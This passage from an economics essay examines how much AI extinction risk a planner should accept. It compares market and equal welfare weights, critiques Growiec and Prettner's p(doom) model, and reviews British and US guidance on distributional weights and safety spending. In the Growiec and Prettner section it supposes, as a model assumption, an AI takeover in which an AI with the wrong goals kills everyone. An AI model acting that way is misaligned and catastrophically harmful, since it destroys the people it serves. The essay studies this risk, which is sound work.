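| Same ū formula as before | 0.75 / 6 / 7.6 | 20.5% | 33.9% | 16.8% | 7.2% |
| 1.5 | 3 / 6 / 13.1 | 14.8% | 19.8% | 12.0% | 3.6% |
| 1 | 6 / 6 / 6 | 20.7% | 13.7% | 17.0% | 2.4% |
| 0.6 | 10.4 / 6 / 3.2 | 23.0% | 9.2% | 19.0% | 1.5% |

With an elasticity of 1.5, the market still understates society's tolerance when everyone gains, though by much less. With an elasticity of 1 or 0.6, it overstates that tolerance even when everyone's consumption rises tenfold. The finding that equal weights can justify more extinction risk therefore depends heavily on the elasticity. When gains go mostly to the rich, the market overstates society's tolerance at every elasticity in the table, so that finding is much more robust.

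If everyone has γ = 2 and the elasticity is 1, every person would accept a 13 percent chance of extinction for a tenfold gain, and so would both planners. When most of the gains go to the rich, the planner using market weights would accept an 8.5 percent chance and the planner using equal weights 1.0 percent. So the near-agreement at 3 percent in the earlier table also depends on how the value of life varies with income.

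The evidence is thinnest for lower-income people, who matter most under equal weights. Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe (2019), in *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis*, note that economists know less about these people's values than about those of people in high-income countries. The estimates also compare different people, so they may not show how one person's attitude would change if AI made her ten times richer.

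Letting ū differ between groups also has an awkward consequence. If v is 6 for everyone, a year of life contributes 24 units to total utility for a poor person and 6 for a middle-group person, so the planner would treat the poor person's survival as four times as important. Someone who rejects this must either doubt the estimates of what poor people would pay or change how the planner compares poor people's utility with other people's.

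Governments usually avoid the problem by working in dollars. The OECD recommends that an analysis covering several countries normally use a different value of life for each, based on its income. This counts lives much as market weights do, so preventing a death in a rich country can count several times as much as preventing one in a poor country. The OECD accepts a single value in some cases, such as a common policy of the European Union, where each country typically has one vote.

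### What else the comparison assumes

The calculations again assume that an extra dollar brings people with γ = 1 and people with γ = 2 the same utility when they consume $40,000. The table shows how the equal-weight results change if that level is $10,000 or $190,000, with v for each group set from the original ū values.

| Consumption at which an extra dollar brings equal utility | RRA for a shared loss | Everyone gains tenfold | Most gains go to the rich |
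|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 1.86 | 30.8% | 13.2% |
| $40,000 | 1.96 | 33.9% | 7.2% |
| $190,000 | 1.99 | 35.2% | 4.3% |

The figures for market weights stay at 1.36, 20.5 percent and 16.8 percent. Doubling a person's utility also doubles her marginal utility and halves her market weight, so her weighted utility doesn't change. At all three levels, equal weights make the planner more cautious about a shared loss and about gains that go to the rich, and less cautious when everyone gains.

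The calculations also fix market weights at today's consumption, but a tenfold gain would raise a rich person's weight from 4.75 to 47.5. If the planner used the market weights that would hold after most of the gains went to the rich, the acceptable probability would rise from 16.8 to 21 percent. Under market weights, but not equal weights, a policy that enriched a small group would thus look better once that group had become rich.

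Adding up individual attitudes may also be the wrong way to judge extinction. In the survey on life satisfaction, some respondents refused any gamble for society that involved death, however good the other outcomes were. If the planner had to respect their view, the acceptable probability of extinction would be zero under any positive weights.

### Why Growiec and Prettner's planner accepts so little

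Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also ask how much extinction risk a benevolent planner would accept. In their main comparison, consumption grows by 1.75 percent a year without an AI takeover. With a takeover, it grows by 30 percent a year, unless the AI has the wrong goals and kills everyone immediately. The planner discounts future utility by 3 percent a year.

With γ = 1.5, which they consider realistic, the planner accepts at most a 0.28 percent chance of extinction. With γ = 2, the limit is about 0.001 percent. Both limits are far below the 4.9 percent that Jones finds with γ = 2 and slower growth, and risk aversion alone cannot explain the difference.

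Most of the difference between Jones's results and those of Growiec and Prettner comes from how they value being alive. Jones uses evidence on what people pay to avoid small risks of death. Growiec and Prettner instead set utility at zero at a minimum level of consumption, below which people die. Their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times this minimum, which would be less than a dollar a year for someone who consumes $40,000 a year, so life at today's consumption looks enormously better than death.

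The next table gives the value of a year of life that their results imply, and what their planner would accept if v were 6 today, as in Jones's work, and nothing else changed.

| γ | Acceptable probability in their paper | Implied v today | Acceptable probability if v is 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 11 | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 430 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 47,000 | 8% |

A v of 47,000 would mean an average person would pay $400 to avoid a 1-in-4.7-million chance of losing one year of life. No evidence on the value of life supports a figure anywhere near this. Their conclusion that AI must be almost completely safe is therefore much less secure than their more general finding that the acceptable risk falls as γ rises.

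Their planner treats humanity as a single consumer, so it corresponds to neither market weights nor equal weights. In the example economy, a single person with γ = 2 and average consumption would accept a 13 percent chance of extinction for a tenfold gain. If everyone has γ = 2 and the same ū, the planner with market weights accepts 4.8 percent and the planner with equal weights accepts 32.2 percent.

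Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that they leave out aversion to inequality, and argue that including it would strengthen their warning about AI with the wrong goals. That would be true if the gains from AI went mainly to the rich. But if the gains reached everyone and poor people placed a low value on a year of life, giving the poor more weight would make the planner accept more risk.

They also expect a few political leaders or heads of AI companies to make the real decision, and they think these people have an exceptionally low aversion to existential risk. Calculations with γ at or below one partly represent this possibility. With a γ of 0.7, the planner would build the AI at any risk short of certain extinction. This result describes what happens if the boldest people decide, with no weight given to the risk anyone else would accept.

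## Adjusting market figures for unequal wealth

A government considering a limit on risky AI development needs to know what the limit would cost and how much people value the protection. Markets can help estimate the cost. If AI shares lose $100 billion when the government announces the limit, the loss roughly measures what shareholders expect the limit to cost them. An analyst can use this figure without weighting people by wealth, as markets do, if she works out who gains and who loses and then decides how much each person's dollars should count.

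### Weighting each group's dollars

Multiplying a person's willingness to pay by her marginal utility turns it back into a change in utility, which removes the market weight. Analysts approximate this by multiplying each group's willingness to pay by a distributional weight,

weight = (average income / group income)^η,

where η is the percentage by which marginal utility falls when income rises by 1 percent. If people consume their whole income and have constant relative risk aversion, η is the same as γ. With η = 1, a dollar counts four times as much for someone on a quarter of the average income as for someone on the average. With η = 1.4 it counts seven times as much.

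Suppose that in the example economy of 100 people, a safety rule would remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that halves everyone's consumption. Each of the 50 poor people would pay $10 for this, each of the 40 people in the middle group $40, and each of the 10 rich people $132. The total is about $3,420. The rule costs $4,000, so its cost exceeds its benefit if every dollar counts equally. The table shows the net benefit of the rule with and without weights.

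| Who pays the $4,000 | No income weights | η = 1 | η = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rich, $400 each | −$580 | +$3,040 | +$4,780 |
| Everyone, $40 each | −$580 | −$5,810 | −$10,340 |

If the money comes out of the profits of rich AI owners, the rule fails without the weights and passes with them. If companies pass the whole cost on through higher prices, the weights make the rule look worse, because each poor person pays $40 for protection she values at $10. With the weights, the rule passes as long as companies pass on less than about a third of the cost, and this limit is almost the same for both values of η. It is therefore much more important for the analyst to know who will pay than to know η exactly.

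She also has to estimate willingness to pay separately for each group. If she applied the market's RRA of 1.36 to everyone, she would conclude that a poor person would pay only about $8, and the weights would multiply the error. Even with correct estimates, a single η corrects for market weights only partly when people have different attitudes to risk. A poor person with γ = 2 has 16 times the marginal utility of someone in the middle group, but a weight of only 7 when η is 1.4.

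### Official guidance in Britain and the United States

British officials assess spending proposals using HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026). Its weight for an income group is the national median income divided by the group's median income, raised to the power 1.3, with incomes adjusted for household size and make-up. Using the national median instead of the national average multiplies every weight by the same number, so it does not change which policies pass. Analysts who use the weights must also show the results without them.

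The Treasury uses a lower value when it compares people at different times. Its *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* cites estimates of 1.0, 1.3 and 1.5, and adopts 1.0. A pound for someone four times as rich as a person today therefore counts a quarter as much as a pound for that person if the richer one lives in the future, but about a sixth as much if both are alive now. Stanton criticised climate models for a larger inconsistency of this kind.

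The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells federal agencies how to compare the costs and benefits of regulations. The 2023 revision of its guidance, Circular A-4, offered agencies the same formula with an η of 1.4. The weights were optional, and an agency that made the weighted estimate its main result also had to publish the traditional sum of dollars. OMB noted that the traditional sum, though sometimes called "unweighted", also uses weights.

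The revision took effect for proposed rules on 1 March 2024 and for most final rules on 1 January 2025, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2023). On 31 January 2025, the president ordered OMB to revoke it and bring back the 2003 version (White House, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, 2025). The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, reports that the 2003 version is back in force. The order is about reducing the cost of regulation and does not discuss income weights, so the withdrawal is not evidence that the method failed.

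The method is hard to apply in practice. *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (2025) examines problems with the models and data that agencies would need. OMB warned that weighted estimates become less informative when an agency cannot identify precisely who pays and who benefits. This is a serious problem for AI because nobody knows which workers or regions a future disaster would hurt most.

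### One value for every life

US agencies already depart from willingness to pay when they value lives, because they use a single value of a statistical life for all Americans, whatever their income. OMB put the agencies' usual central estimates at $10 million to $12 million as of 2022.

Suppose a rule removes a 1 in 10,000 risk of death. If the agency values a statistical life at $10 million, it counts a benefit of $1,000 for each person. If the amount people would pay is proportional to their income, and someone on $40,000 would pay $1,000, then someone on $10,000 would pay $250 and someone on $190,000 would pay $4,750. Counting $1,000 for everyone is the same as multiplying these amounts by distributional weights with η = 1.

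OMB therefore told agencies not to apply income weights to these values again. Weighting them again with η = 1 would count a poor person's life as four times as valuable as that of someone with an average income. OMB also treated the single value as equivalent to using its own η of 1.4, but this is true only if the value of life rises by 1.4 percent when income rises by 1 percent. Most of the estimates in the previous section are below 1.4.

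Using a single value of life for everyone also differs from weighting everyone's welfare equally. With γ = 2 and ū = 7, a year of life is worth 3 units of utility to someone on $10,000 and 6 units to someone on $40,000. A planner who weights their welfare equally would therefore prioritize the richer person's survival, while an agency that uses a single value of life would treat the two alike.

The practice can harm poor people if they have to pay for the protection. Suppose the rule above costs everyone $600. An agency that compares that cost with a $1,000 benefit will approve the rule, although a person on $10,000 would have paid only $250 for it. She gains if somebody else pays. OMB advised agencies to weight costs and benefits consistently. With η = 1, her $600 cost would count as $2,400, which exceeds the $1,000 benefit and shows that the rule makes her worse off.

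### How much to spend on preventing extinction

Jones estimates what society should spend on reducing AI's existential risk using a single value of life, $10 million. Multiplying that by a 1 percent risk of death gives $100,000 per person. If the danger lies within the next two decades, this could justify spending about 5 percent of GDP each year, provided the spending works.

OMB stresses that the value of a statistical life applies only to small changes in risk. A 1 percent risk is much larger than those most regulations address, but multiplying the risk by v is still fairly accurate. With γ = 2 and v = 6, the average American would give up 5.7 percent of her consumption to remove a 1 percent risk, and multiplication gives 6 percent. She would give up 37.5 percent to remove a 10 percent risk, for which multiplication gives 60 percent.

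The $10 million comes from evidence such as the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs, not from share or bond prices. Jones's figure therefore counts everyone equally and reflects the trade-offs that fairly ordinary Americans, rather than wealthy investors, make between money and the risk of death.

For a risk that everybody shares, however, a single value may give the same total as individual valuations. If valuations are proportional to consumption in the example economy, a poor person would pay $25,000 to remove a 1 percent risk of extinction, someone in the middle group $100,000 and a rich person $475,000. The average is again $100,000. A single value would give a different total if the danger fell mainly on the rich or the poor.

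The difference between people still matters when a government decides who should pay. Spread over 20 years, $100,000 is $5,000 a year, and charging everyone that amount would take half of a poor person's consumption. A tax proportional to consumption would take $1,250 a year from her and $23,750 from a rich person, the most each would willingly pay. If removing the risk cost less than this tax would raise, a proportional tax could leave everyone better off.

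Spending may also fail to reduce the risk, and Jones's model allows for this. If s is the share of GDP that society spends on safety, the best level satisfies

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, and the value of life is measured in years of consumption. Jones uses deliberately low figures of 0.1 for effectiveness, 0.1 percent for the risk and 180 years for the value of life. Their product is 1.8 percent, so society should spend almost 1.8 percent of GDP on reducing the risk. Halving the value of life would roughly halve that share.

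Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. He varied the risk without any spending from 0 to 2 percent, the value of life from $5 million to $15 million, and the effectiveness of spending from removing none of the risk to removing all of it. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the simulations, but zero in 33 percent, where the risk was too small or spending too ineffective to justify any. If either the risk or the effectiveness of spending is reduced to a fifth of its value in his central assumptions, the best level falls to zero.

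The case for spending at least something is therefore fairly strong, but the amount depends on evidence about safety spending, and hardly any such evidence exists. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he could not say exactly what the right number was. These simulations also leave out any concern for future generations. When Jones included a modest concern for them, the average rose to 18.4 percent.

He compares AI with the Covid pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP when faced with a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. At $10 million per life, removing that risk would have been worth $30,000 per person, or more than 30 percent of GDP per head. The country gave up less than a seventh of that amount. This does not prove that Americans value life less than agencies assume, because people may have been willing to give up more than they did, and the measures they took did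 not remove the whole risk.

### Leaving inequality to taxes and transfers

Many economists object to distributional weights because they would rather address inequality through taxes and transfers. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser made this argument in 1979, and Louis Kaplow later developed it.

The earlier example of the two flood defences shows its appeal. One defence was worth $1,900 to each of 10 rich people, and the other $100 to each of 50 poor people. Suppose the town builds the first, charges each rich person $1,000 and gives each poor person $200. Everyone is then better off than if the town had built the second.

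Taxing the rich may discourage them from earning more. Always choosing projects that favour the poor may have the same effect, because people who become richer lose the benefit. On this view, weights have the same drawback as taxes and also lead governments to choose less valuable projects.

This is a good argument if the town actually makes the payments. In its response to comments on the 2023 revision, OMB repeated its view that costless redistribution from winners to losers is "not likely to be realized or even approximated". Income taxes also treat people with the same income alike. If an AI failure injures one of two nurses on the same pay, a change in tax rates cannot compensate the injured nurse without also paying the other.

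Extinction would leave nobody to compensate. After a survivable disaster, victims could be compensated only if someone could still pay. A bankrupt developer could not, and the disaster might also ruin the government's finances, so the government would have to collect the money in advance.

But a government can pay people beforehand for bearing the risk. With γ = 2 and v = 6, the average American would accept a 1 percent chance of extinction in return for about $2,600 a year for life. If all 340 million Americans felt the same way, the payments would total about $880 billion a year, more than the roughly $700 billion that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest in 2026. If AI remained profitable after covering these payments, every American with these preferences would be at least as well off by her own judgement, and the objection to weights would succeed.

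AI companies are investing without making such payments. Paying only Americans would also leave out people in other countries, who would die too. And with the same preferences, no amount of money would persuade the average American to accept more than about a 14 percent chance of extinction, because her utility has an upper limit.

Advance payments would not remove the influence of wealth either. If valuations are proportional to consumption, a person on $10,000 would accept a quarter of what the average American would, so a developer could buy her agreement for less. Jones raises the possibility of taxing AI chips to fund safety research. Developers would then pay for some of the danger they create, and the money would go toward reducing it rather than compensating people for it.

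### Problems that weights cannot solve

Distributional weights do not help if the original figure measures the wrong thing.

One problem with weighting is that it gives more influence to poor people's beliefs as well as to their losses. In the earlier example with log utility, the rich are less worried about a disaster than everyone else. If everyone would lose the same percentage of consumption, applying weights with η = 1 to what people would pay to prevent the disaster raises the implied probability from 5.7 to 9.1 percent, even though nobody has learned anything new about the danger. An analyst can separate beliefs from losses by asking what each group would pay to avoid a risk of a stated size.

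Weighting also cannot account for a harm that the price leaves out. The investor who gained $400 a year from AI while adding slightly to everyone's risk would still show a gain under any positive weight. The Treasury lists such externalities, along with buyers' poor information, among the reasons market prices can fail to reflect social value. The analyst has to estimate the harm to other people separately and subtract it.

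Extinction has no market price to correct. The Treasury recommends inferring values from people's behaviour, and using surveys only when reliable behavioural evidence is not available. Behaviour shows what people would pay to reduce their own risk of death, but not whether they think the end of humanity is worse than the same number of separate deaths.

An analyst can still do a break-even calculation, which OMB suggested for catastrophes whose probability is hard to estimate. It shows how much a rule would have to reduce the risk to justify its cost. At $10 million per life, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion. A rule that cost $34 billion would therefore break even if it lowered the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000. At $5 million per life, it would have to lower the probability by 1 in 50,000. Officials would still have to judge whether the rule could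 achieve that, and OMB warned agencies not to present such results as certain.
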